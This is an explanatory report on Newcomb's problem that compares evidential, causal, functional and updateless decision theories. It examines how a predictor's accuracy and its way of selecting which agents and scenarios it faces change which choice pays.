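# How Predictors in Newcomb-Style Problems Select the Scenarios an Agent Faces

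## Newcomb's problem, its predictor and the decision theories that answer it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this and that the predictor is usually right, but can no longer change what the boxes hold.

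| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) recounts that the philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it in 1963, published it in 1969, and returned to it in 1974 and 1993. Philosophers still disagree about the answer. They have also developed a family of Newcomb-style problems, in which a predictor forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. Forum writers often call the predictor Omega.

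*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) states several conditions that most writers leave unstated. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It examines the agent and then either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The agent gets ample time to think only after that. This order is essential, because deliberation before the prediction could causally influence it. The agent cares only about the money from this one episode and values each dollar as much as the last.

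### The two arguments and the 50.05% threshold

The case for two-boxing is a dominance argument. The opaque box is already full or empty when the agent chooses. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more either way, so the agent can prefer it without knowing what the opaque box contains.

Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) objected that dominance reasoning assumes the states are probabilistically independent of the actions, and that "the million is in the box" is not independent in this way. One can redraw the table with columns that might be independent of the choice, "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". If the predictor is right, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If it is wrong, one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000,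 so neither option dominates. A two-boxer can answer that causal independence is what matters. The agent's choice has no effect on the contents of the box, however well it correlates with them, so on that view the original table is the right one.

The case for one-boxing is a calculation of expected value. Let R be the probability that the forecast is right given the choice the agent actually makes (its conditional accuracy, which can differ from the share of all forecasts that are right), and suppose that R is the same for both choices. Then:

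One box: R × $1,000,000

Both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

The first value exceeds the second when 2,000,000 × R is greater than 1,001,000, or R is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At R = 0.9, the two values are $900,000 and $101,000.

Nozick presumed that if the predictor were right with probability 0.6, everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks he was wrong and that many people would take one. Both claims are guesses about people, but at 0.6 the expected value of taking one box is already $600,000, against $401,000 for taking both, so the arithmetic gives no reason to change one's mind somewhere between 0.6 and near-certainty.

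The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two prizes. With a visible prize K and a hidden prize M, it is 1/2 + K/(2M), or 0.55 when M is ten times K. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports the same switching point in a simulated Newcomb's problem, where each learning agent sets a probability p of one-boxing. The agents learned to two-box against predictors with accuracy below 0.55 and to one-box against more accurate ones. At an accuracy of 0.5, the predictor guesses at random, so its forecast doesn't depend on p and the agent does better by taking the visible prize as well.

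### Four decision theories

Under each of the main decision theories, an agent maximises expected utility. For each possible act, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent took that act, and adds up the products. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), three of the theories disagree over how to interpret "would come about if". In the rules below, V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and E is the expected value. The worked answers assume a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

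**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent chooses the act a that maximises

E(V | Act = a, Observation = x).

One-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares's paper mistakenly gives $999,000.) Two-boxing is strong evidence that the box is empty, so its expected value is $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box.

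**Causal decision theory (CDT)** replaces conditioning with an intervention. The agent maximises

E(V | do(Act = a), Observation = x),

where the operator "do", from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the act by hand, recalculates everything causally downstream of it and leaves the rest alone. The contents of the opaque box are not downstream. If p is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. The agent takes both boxes, whatever p is.

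Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains the difference between these two rules in statistical terms. A conditional expectation describes how well the people who in fact perform an act fare. A causal expectation describes how well the whole population would fare if something outside them made them all perform it. Most people who in fact take one box are rich, but forcing the two-boxers to take only one box after the predictor had left would have made each of them $1,000 poorer.

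**Functional decision theory (FDT)** also uses an intervention, but on a different object. The agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function, and asks which output would do best given that everything that computes or models the function shares that output. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares the agent maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

where P is the agent's probability distribution and G is a graph of what depends on what, with logical dependence included. Their comparison is with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet nobody who imagines one of them giving a different answer to a sum should hold the other's answer fixed. A good predictor contains something like a second calculator. When the agent supposes that its procedure returns "one box", it supposes that the predictor's model returned the same, and the values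 are again $990,000 and $11,000. The agent takes one box.

EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons, but they disagree in the smoking lesion problem, which has no predictor. In that problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. On Yudkowsky and Soares's analysis, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, whereas CDT and FDT agents smoke. The lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so it does not depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some refinements of EDT also recommend smoking, and with it two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

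A difficulty for FDT is that the agent must reason about what would follow if a fixed function returned something that it does not return, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a general method for constructing the graph G. The standard by which they recommend FDT is also disputed. The critical review *On Functional Decision Theory* presents their case as resting on judging a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, a standard that a two-boxer need not accept.

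**Updateless decision theory (UDT)** began with a forum post by Wei Dai, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai pictures the agent as a program that receives an input and must return an output. The agent asks what would follow, in every world that it cares about, from its program returning this output on this input, and it counts the effects on any other program that is logically equivalent to its own. The later form of the theory, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out, has the agent choose the whole mapping f from inputs to outputs that maximises

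EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to history E if it implements f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. Only after finding the best mapping does the agent look up its entry for the input it has received. In Newcomb's problem there are two mappings to compare, one that ends in one-boxing and one that ends in two-boxing. Given a predictor whose forecast tracks the mapping, they are worth $990,000 and $11,000, and the agent takes one box.

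### Acts, policies and the moment of choice

A UDT agent evaluates policies instead of single acts, and it evaluates them with the probabilities it had before it observed anything. These two differences from CDT and EDT are easy to confuse.

A policy is a plan that gives a response to every observation the agent might make. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which an agent can earn more by choosing a policy than by choosing each response separately. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The same person simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Of the four possible policies, taking $20 on both sides of the coin earns $20, taking $10 on both earns $10, and the two mixed policies earn nothing. An agent that compares policies therefore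 takes the $20. An agent that chooses only its response to the side it sees has to guess what its simulated counterpart does, and if it expects the counterpart to take $10, it does best by taking $10 too. The first version of UDT had this flaw. In a discussion attached to *UDT1.01*, Dai recalls having assumed that choosing the best output for each input would somehow produce the best overall strategy.

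The other difference concerns updating. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it observes anything about its situation. When it updates, it discards the possibilities that its observations rule out and rescales the rest. Both *Towards a New Decision Theory* and the LessWrong page illustrate this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it forecasts that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the forecast is reliable and the coin has landed heads. An agent that has updated gives tails a probability of zero, so paying only loses it $100. Under the prior, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. A UDT agent pays when it sees heads. CDT and EDT agents refuse,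 although both would have agreed to pay if someone had asked them early enough.

A UDT agent can still use evidence, because its policy can call for different responses to different observations. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives an example with an urn of red and white balls, where the best policy makes the same forecasts as ordinary Bayesian updating. The two methods give different results when what the agent would do after one observation affects what happens in a case where it observes something else.

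FDT is close to UDT on the first of these points. Yudkowsky and Soares write their formula for acts but say in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranges over policies. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) had already treated the choice of policies and the use of logical counterfactuals (suppositions about what one's own procedure returns) as separate insights, either of which an agent could adopt without the other.

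These distinctions don't change the answers to the standard problem. The agent sees the same thing whether the opaque box is full or empty, so a policy amounts to a single act and the agent has nothing informative to update on. The distinctions begin to matter when both boxes are transparent.

### Why this agent faces this problem

The usual statement of Newcomb's problem specifies what the predictor does with its forecast, but not why this agent faces this problem. A scenario consists of the problem posed, what the predictor has done and what the agent sees. Some rule, known or unknown, determines which scenario occurs, and that rule may or may not depend on how the agent would respond. The rest of this report addresses what an agent should assume about this selection rule, and how far the disagreement between the decision theories depends on that assumption.

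Neal closes the gap by stipulating two conditions. The players must include people who take one box and people who take two, and nothing a player knows about herself may change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given her choice. To show what can go wrong without the second condition, he uses an imaginary game show that Viger, Hefer and Viger invented in 2019. Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99% of the time, interviews the contestants and fills the boxes. Cassandra's only question to one contestant was whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and she is. Nearly all philosophy students in the story, including her classmates, favour two-boxing.

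Before deciding, the student can work out that her opaque box is almost certainly empty. Let q be the small probability that it is full. Cassandra based her prediction only on the student's department, so q is the same whichever option the student picks. One-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so an EDT agent in her place takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. Although the prizes are the standard ones and Cassandra's 99% record is genuine, the student's expected payoff from one-boxing is far below the $990,000 it first appeared to be. Neal then changes the example so that the student has only just joined the department and has not heard what her classmates think. If she regards herself as typical of them, her choice becomes evidence of theirs, and therefore of Cassandra's prediction, so EDT can again favour one-boxing.

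## What "the predictor is usually right" assumes about who is asked

Cassandra, the oracle in that game show, is right about 99% of contestants. This is her overall accuracy, the share of all her predictions that are right, and it lumps one-boxers and two-boxers together. An agent who wants to know what a choice is likely to earn needs her conditional accuracy instead. Call it R1 for people who take one box and R2 for people who take two, and let t be the share of one-boxers among the people she asks. Then:

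Overall accuracy = t × R1 + (1 − t) × R2

The expected values that an EDT agent compares contain R1 and R2 but not t:

One box: R1 × $1,000,000

Both boxes: $1,000 + (1 − R2) × $1,000,000

One-boxing is worth more than two-boxing when R1 + R2 is above 1.001. If R1 and R2 are equal, each must be above 0.5005, the same threshold as before. If they differ, a high overall accuracy may be a very poor guide to what one-boxing earns.

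### A predictor that always says "two boxes"

Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 people take both boxes, and that a predictor forecasts "two boxes" for everyone without looking at them. It is right 95% of the time, although it is right about every two-boxer (R2 = 1) and wrong about every one-boxer (R1 = 0). It leaves every opaque box empty, so one-boxing earns nothing and two-boxing earns $1,000. An EDT agent who knows how this predictor works therefore takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. Guessing at random would not raise R1 + R2 above 1, because a predictor that forecasts one-boxing with the same probability p for everyone has R1 = p and R2 = 1 − p.

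In a recollection that Neal quotes, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker says he at first pictured the predictor in much this way. He thought almost everyone would obviously take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by predicting that choice for everyone. He later accepted that he had been wrong about how people choose.

The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Newcomb's many problems* (1975), used the difference between the two kinds of accuracy to object to the problem. As Neal reports the argument, "highly accurate" may mean only that overall accuracy is close to 1. If one-boxers and two-boxers are very unequal in number, R1 or R2 could still be low. An EDT agent can't calculate expected utilities without R1 and R2, so the problem as usually stated has no determinate solution.

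The arithmetic supports Levi, but how much doubt remains depends on the proportion of one-boxers to two-boxers. If people divide evenly, as Nozick thought they nearly did, overall accuracy is the average of R1 and R2. A 95% record then means that R1 and R2 add up to 1.9, so an EDT agent takes one box however the errors are split between the two groups. If 95% of people are two-boxers, the same record is possible with R1 = 0, in which case an EDT agent takes both boxes. But if the predictor recognised even one in every 900 one-boxers and kept its 95% record, one-boxing would be the better choice for an EDT agent, at about $1,111 against $1,058. Recognising so few is enough because the hidden prize is so much larger than the visible one. If it were only ten times as large, the predictor would have to recognise about 10.6% of one-boxers.

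Someone who knows only the predictor's overall accuracy can compare it with the share of people who make the more common choice. If the accuracy exceeds that share by at least a tenth of a percentage point, R1 + R2 is above 1.001, but if it only equals that share, the predictor may have no skill.

Neal replies to Levi that the accuracy claim is naturally about the predictor's skill, which doesn't depend on how many people of each kind turn up. He therefore requires R1 and R2 to equal a single figure R. Schmidtz and Wright also treat the accuracy as conditional. They use a table that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey added to decision theory, which lists the probability of each state given each act, such as the probability that the predictor forecast one box given that you took one.

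This is a reasonable way to complete a thought experiment, since its author can stipulate whatever the puzzle needs, but it is less help to an agent who has only a track record to go on. In a 1992 experiment that Neal describes, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky avoided the ambiguity by giving participants both of the numbers that an EDT agent needs. They told 40 participants that 92% of people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, against 17% of people who took both. The first box held 20 points. On these figures, one-boxing is worth an average of 230 points and two-boxing 62.5, and 65% of the participants took one box. The program that supposedly predicted their choices didn't exist and the stakes were about a dollar, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people choose when they think hard.

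### Two joint distributions of prediction and choice

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, also claim that the problem is underspecified, but for a different reason. They argue that one-boxers and two-boxers assume different joint distributions of the prediction and the choice. Write y for the agent's choice and g for the predictor's forecast. The one-boxer's reasoning uses

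P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y).

The predictor's skill fixes P(g | y), and the agent is free to set P(y). The two-boxer's reasoning uses

P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g) = P(y) × P(g).

Here the predictor fixes P(g), and the agent sets a distribution over choices that is the same whatever the forecast was. Another version of the paper, *What does Newcomb’s Paradox Teach us?*, writes out the expected payoffs. Under the one-boxer's distribution, the agent maximises

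P(both) × [$1,000 × P(forecast both | both) + $1,001,000 × P(forecast one | both)] + P(one) × $1,000,000 × P(forecast one | one),

and does best by setting P(one) to 1 if the forecasts are accurate enough. Under the two-boxer's distribution, the conditional probabilities become plain ones:

P(both) × [$1,000 × P(forecast both) + $1,001,000 × P(forecast one)] + P(one) × $1,000,000 × P(forecast one).

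The agent now does best by setting P(one) to zero, however likely each forecast is.

Probability theory allows anyone to factorise a joint distribution in either order. The conflict comes from the two-boxer's extra step, which replaces P(y | g) with P(y). Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice, and the agent takes both boxes with probability 0.75:

| | Agent takes both | Agent takes one |
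|---|---|---|
| Forecast: both | 0.675 | 0.025 |
| Forecast: one | 0.075 | 0.225 |

The agent takes both boxes about 96% of the time when the forecast is "both" (0.675 out of 0.7), but only 25% of the time when the forecast is "one" (0.075 out of 0.3). The choice is therefore not independent of the forecast. Wolpert and Benford prove that with any such accuracy above one half, the two can be independent only if the agent is certain to choose one particular option. They conclude that the two sides are playing different games, that each side is right about its own game, and that the predictor's exact accuracy is irrelevant.

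Neal objects that the distribution attributed to the two-boxer ignores the problem's defining feature, the predictor's having some skill. But a two-boxer doesn't need that distribution, because her argument relies only on causal independence. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Neal quotes, insisted that causal decision theory (CDT) weighs each possible state of the world by its unconditional probability. So a CDT agent can agree that the forecast will match her choice 90% of the time and still take both boxes.

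Neal is right about CDT. Wolpert and Benford's independent distribution does describe one predictor that is usually right, which predicts "two boxes" for everybody. Its forecast is independent of the choice, and its overall accuracy is 95% because 95% of the people it asks take both boxes. This is Levi's ambiguity again, and the case for two-boxing doesn't depend on it.

### A realistic predictor that works from categories

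Defining "accurate" doesn't settle whether any real predictor could be accurate in that sense, or whether a participant should believe that the accuracy figure applies to her. Neal allows the predictor to draw its participants from a restricted group, such as people between 15 and 75, or people who have read a book on decision theory. The group must include people who make each choice, and some who are inclined to think carefully, since the puzzle is about which choice careful thought supports. But its members can't all be perfectly rational, because they would then all choose the same option and the predictor would need no skill.

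Neal's predictor does not simulate anyone's thoughts, a method he treats separately. It sorts people into categories using ordinary facts, such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course and how large their brain is. For each category it knows the share w of the population and the proportion q who take one box. It then forecasts one-boxing for people in that category with a probability p of its own choosing. Summing over the categories gives:

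R1 = Σ(p × q × w) / Σ(q × w)

R2 = Σ((1 − p) × (1 − q) × w) / Σ((1 − q) × w)

In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and 20% are in a category where 55% do, so one-boxers make up 15% of the population. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category, it is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, it has to forecast one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then right about 77% of each group.

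This predictor's overall accuracy is also 77%. A predictor that always predicts "two boxes" without looking at anyone would be right 85% of the time in the same population. Yet an EDT agent takes both boxes when she faces the 85% predictor and only one when she faces the 77% predictor, where her expected payoff is $770,000 from one-boxing and $231,000 from two-boxing.

The predictor also has to find out what people in each category do, and their answers to a hypothetical question may not match their actual choices. Neal imagines an unscrupulous predictor that tells a trial group it has accuracy R, fakes the evidence and watches what they choose. If their choices would allow it to reach R, it can run the problem honestly with later participants. If not, it tries a lower figure on a new group. Neal concedes that there might be no figure above 0.5005 that the predictor could claim and then achieve,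 though he thinks this unlikely.

He argues that a participant should take both boxes from such a predictor. Her choice and the forecast match only because common causes, such as upbringing or education, shaped both her and the people the predictor collected its data from. The smoking lesion problem has the same structure, and few people think it wise to give up smoking in that problem merely because smoking would be bad news.

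Neal is less sure what an FDT agent would do, because a predictor that looks up a category contains no model of the agent's reasoning. If she two-boxes, she usually leaves with $1,000, and FDT loses the advantage over CDT that Yudkowsky and Soares claim for it. If she one-boxes, she has to suppose that past participants would have chosen differently if her procedure had produced a different output, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

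### What a participant may know about herself

Neal's condition on self-knowledge, stated exactly, is

Pr(correct | one box, B) = Pr(correct | both boxes, B) = R,

where B is everything the participant knows. It includes where she lives, whether she has a headache, and which way she first leaned when she heard the problem. Neal tolerates small departures from R, since no real participant could satisfy the equation perfectly.

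A participant who knows her own category, and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it, does not satisfy the condition, because for her the chance that the box is full is p whichever option she takes. The graduate student in the game show was close to this position. If the participant doesn't know her category, the condition holds exactly, even if she knows every w, q and p. She has to average over the categories she might be in, weighting each by its share of the population, which gives the formula for R1 or R2. It is hard to imagine her not knowing her category if the categories are age groups, but plausible if they depend on gene variants or brain volume.

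In the intermediate case, a participant knows her category but has little idea how people in it choose. Neal gives four steps for working out what she should believe. She starts with a prior over the one-boxing rate in every category. She learns that the predictor has accuracy R and discards any combination of rates that would make that accuracy impossible. She then treats her own choice as one more observation, giving more weight to one-boxing being common in her category if she takes one box, and less if she takes both. Finally, she works out which forecasts the predictor must be making for people like her.

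The table below gives his results for two categories, with an advertised accuracy of 0.7 and a prior under which every one-boxing rate is equally likely. Each figure is the participant's probability that the forecast was right, which is the same after either choice.

| Sizes of the two categories | Participant in the first | Participant in the second |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.700 | 0.700 |
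| 60% and 40% | 0.727 | 0.660 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.717 | 0.631 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.704 | 0.620 |

When the categories are the same size, the participant can believe the advertised figure exactly. Neal proves this for any number of equal categories, provided that her prior doesn't change when the list of categories is rotated. Under such a prior, nothing distinguishes one category from another, so her probability that the forecast was right is the same in each. These probabilities average to R, so each equals R. The same holds if she doesn't know the sizes of the categories and her prior over sizes and one-boxing rates is symmetric across categories. She can expect two-boxing to be more common in general, as long as she expects it equally of every category.

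A different symmetry explains why each figure in the table is the same after either choice. If her prior treats one-boxing and two-boxing alike, both choices leave her equally confident in the forecast. But that confidence need not equal R. It is lower in a small category, because the predictor can do badly there and still reach its overall target.

The same reasoning applies to facts that the participant knows and the predictor does not use. Suppose the predictor has two equal categories, and the participant knows she has a trait shared by 20% of people. In Neal's calculation, her confidence that a 70% accurate predictor is right about her falls to about 0.56, while for someone without the trait it rises to about 0.73. If she knew she had the trait but didn't know how common it was, her confidence would return to 0.7 under a symmetric prior.

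These departures matter less for an EDT agent than for Neal's definition of a valid Newcomb problem. In the most lopsided case he tabulates, a participant in a small category believes that the forecast is right with probability 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.287 if she takes both. The second probability is far from the advertised 0.7, but the two sum to 1.056, and taking one box is still worth about $769,000, against $714,000 for taking both. None of the cases in his tables would make an EDT agent switch to two boxes.

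Real participants know far more about themselves than these models allow, and Neal regards this private knowledge as the biggest threat to his condition. A participant may think of an argument for two-boxing that seems unusually clever, and doubt that the predictor foresaw it. High accuracy makes such doubts harder to sustain, since participants can more easily believe they are exceptions when the predictor is right 90% of the time than when it is right 99.99% of the time. A predictor can also keep its categories secret.

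The failure is sharper when participants randomise. Suppose half of them take one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly and forecasts each group's more likely choice. It predicts correctly for 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the predictor forecast one-boxing, so the forecast is certain to be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both.

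What a participant does not know can have the reverse effect. Neal describes an "impersonal" predictor that makes the same forecast for everybody, according to what most people do. The participants know that either 95% or 5% of people take one box, but not which. Each possibility starts with a probability of one half. If a participant thinks herself typical and takes one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority becomes

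(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

An EDT agent now values one-boxing at $950,000 and two-boxing at $51,000, so she takes one box. The predictor may still be the one that says "two boxes" to everybody, with the same 950 two-boxers in every 1,000. The only difference is that she doesn't know which choice is more common. Since every opaque box has the same contents, the two-boxers always leave $1,000 richer than the one-boxers. Neal uses this case to argue for two-boxing.

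The calculation works only if participants see themselves as typical. Neal suggests leaving out unusual people and drawing participants from a population they know little about, such as Canadians who bought a can of tomato soup in the past week.

### A predictor that declines to ask some people

Leaving people out can also improve a predictor's record. Suppose a predictor forecasts the choices of 400 people in every 1,000 with 95% accuracy and those of the other 600 with 60% accuracy, and that each figure holds for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. If it asks all 1,000, it is right 380 + 360 = 740 times, or 74% of the time. If it asks only the 400 who are easier to predict, it is right 95% of the time, though it is no better at predicting any particular person.

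An agent who has no idea how readable she is should start with a probability of 0.4 that she is one of the 400. If the predictor invites everyone, being invited doesn't change this, so she expects the forecast to be right with probability 0.74. One-boxing is then worth $740,000 and two-boxing $261,000. If the predictor invites only the 400, she learns from the invitation that she is easy to read, and the values become $950,000 and $51,000.

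She may not know which policy the predictor follows. If she thinks the two equally likely beforehand, the invitation is evidence against the selective policy, because a selective predictor would probably have passed her over:

Pr(selective | invited) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 2/7

Pr(forecast right | invited) = 2/7 × 0.95 + 5/7 × 0.74 = 0.80

A selective predictor's 95% record therefore describes only the people it invites. Someone who has only read about the record and wonders what would happen if she played should not apply it to herself, because there is a 60% chance that the predictor would never invite her.

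The agent may also have private reasons to think she is hard to read. Suppose the screening is imperfect, and 60 of the 600 hard-to-read people get invitations along with the 400. The predictor is right about 380 + 36 = 416 of these 460 people, or just over 90%. But someone who is sure she is one of the 60 should expect an accuracy of 60%. For her, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. An EDT agent still takes one box, but the advantage is much smaller than it would be at 90% accuracy.

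The reason the 400 are easy to read also matters. If 380 of them are two-boxers, the predictor could be right 95% of the time by predicting "two boxes" for all of them, and its accuracy about one-boxers would be zero. Or they may be easy to read because they act on their first impulse, while the other 600 reconsider after the predictor has filled the boxes. In that case, a predictor that asks only the 400 breaks Neal's rule against excluding careful thinkers, and an agent who is still deliberating has some reason to doubt that the 95% applies to her.

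The main calculation assumed that how easy a person is to predict is unrelated to which option they would take. A predictor could instead invite only the people it expects to take both boxes. Every opaque box would then be empty, and people who reliably take one box would rarely be invited.

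## Independent and policy-dependent selection of scenarios

A predictor that invites only the people it expects to take both boxes lets its forecast decide who plays at all. To work out what a policy is worth against such a predictor, an agent has to count the scenarios in which no invitation arrives as well as those in which one does. Let s be a scenario, P(s | π) the probability that it occurs if the agent has policy π, and U(s, π) what the agent gets there by following π. The value of the policy is

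V(π) = Σ P(s | π) × U(s, π),

where the sum runs over all scenarios. Selection is independent if

P(s | π) = P(s)

for every scenario and every policy. It is policy-dependent if the probability of at least one scenario changes with the policy.

Independent selection makes the agent's task much easier if its payoff in each scenario also depends only on its response to what it observes there. The agent can then choose the best response to each observation separately, and it loses nothing by updating, because rescaling the remaining probabilities doesn't change which response is best. Under policy-dependent selection, the response to one observation can change the probability of another, so the expected payoff no longer splits into a separate term for each observation.

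Scenarios can depend on the agent's policy to different degrees. In the simulated Newcomb's problem of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing and forecasts one-boxing with probability p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α). Raising p by one percentage point raises the probability of a full box by 2α − 1 percentage points, which is 0.8 of a point at α = 0.9. If the hidden prize is ten times the visible one, raising p increases the agent's expected payoff only when 2α − 1 is above 0.1, which gives the same accuracy threshold of 0.55 as before.

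*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives a more general model, which builds up the probabilities in steps. The agent's policy can't affect the probabilities for the first state of the world. At each state, either the agent or one of its "dependants" acts, and the act sets the probabilities for the next state. A dependant is any part of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, such as a predictor's model of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the model acts first and the agent second. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a 99% accurate predictor's model one-boxes with probability 0.98p + 0.01. The agent's policy therefore affects the outcome through both the model's act, which determines whether the box is full, and the agent's own act.

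### Causal, evidential and functional independence

Whether P(s | π) equals P(s) depends on how one reads "if the agent has policy π". Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes expected utility with a placeholder in it:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w),

where w is a possible world, u(w) is its utility, and cr(w : a) stands for the agent's credence (degree of belief) in w on the supposition that it performs act a. An evidential decision theorist fills the placeholder with the credence in w conditional on a. A causal decision theorist uses imaging, which transfers the credence in each world to the most similar world in which the agent performs a.

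Each reading gives a different test of independence. A scenario is evidentially independent of the policy if learning the policy would not change its probability. It is causally independent if an outside intervention on the agent's behaviour would not change its probability. It is functionally independent if its probability stays the same when we suppose that the agent's decision procedure returns a different output.

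Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to illustrate the differences between causal, statistical and functional dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends on its output causally and functionally. If that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the correlation is only statistical, because buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the agent's act but depend on it evidentially and functionally. In the smoking lesion problem, cancer depends on smoking only evidentially.

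*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that the causal test also depends on where one intervenes. The paper's graphs have one node for the agent's decision and another for its decision rule, which determines how the agent would respond to each observation. The predictor's forecast depends on the rule. Suppose an experimenter recruits people who face a 99% accurate predictor and assigns each of them an act at random, which the predictor can't foresee. The opaque box will be full equally often for one-boxers and two-boxers, so the two-boxers will average $1,000 more. If she instead assigns decision rules at random before the predictor makes its forecast, the one-boxers will average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000.

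A CDT agent needs the results of the experiment on acts, while an agent that applies causal reasoning to decision rules needs the results of the experiment on rules and takes one box. MacDermott and colleagues call the second theory updateless CDT. On their analysis, functional dependence also matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two agents with the same source code each choose whether to cooperate. An updateless CDT agent defects because changing its rule has no physical effect on its twin, whereas an FDT agent cooperates.

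Once the agent has observed x, the main theories put different probabilities in the place of P(s | π):

CDT: P(s | do(Act = a), Observation = x)

EDT: P(s | Act = a, Observation = x)

UDT: P(s | π)

For anything the predictor did before the agent's choice, the CDT expression reduces to P(s | x), which is the same for every act. The UDT expression does not condition on the observation x. An FDT agent does not condition on x either, and uses it only to identify which output of its procedure it is choosing.

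### Whom the predictor approaches, which problem it poses and what it puts in the boxes

A predictor can let its forecast affect three things: whom it approaches, which problem it poses to them, and what it puts in the boxes. The probability of a scenario in which it approaches the agent is then a product:

P(s | π) = P(approached | π) × P(problem | approached, π) × P(contents | problem, approached, π)

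In the standard problem, only the last factor depends on the policy. Even there, a seemingly harmless restriction can affect the first factor. For example, Neal lets the predictor confine itself to readers of decision theory books, who may lean towards one answer more than other people do.

Suppose that a 99% accurate predictor invites only people it expects to take one box, and fills the opaque box for all of them. The policy of one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the policy of two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010. Anyone who is invited and knows the rule knows that the box is full, so CDT and EDT agents would take both boxes. The predictor therefore almost never invites them. A UDT agent takes one box because that policy is worth more.

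In one example of a predictor that chooses the problem, someone set up two tables years ago, one with a full opaque box and the other with an empty one. The predictor sends the people it expects to one-box to the table with the full box, and everyone else to the other. The contents of the boxes don't depend on any forecast, but the policies of one-boxing and two-boxing are again worth $990,000 and $11,000, respectively.

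If the predictor can choose between very different problems, a policy has to cover all of them, including those the agent never faces. Meacham calls a plan this broad a "comprehensive strategy", a function that maps every decision problem to one of its available acts. Without one, the agent can't work out how its response to one problem affects its chances of facing another.

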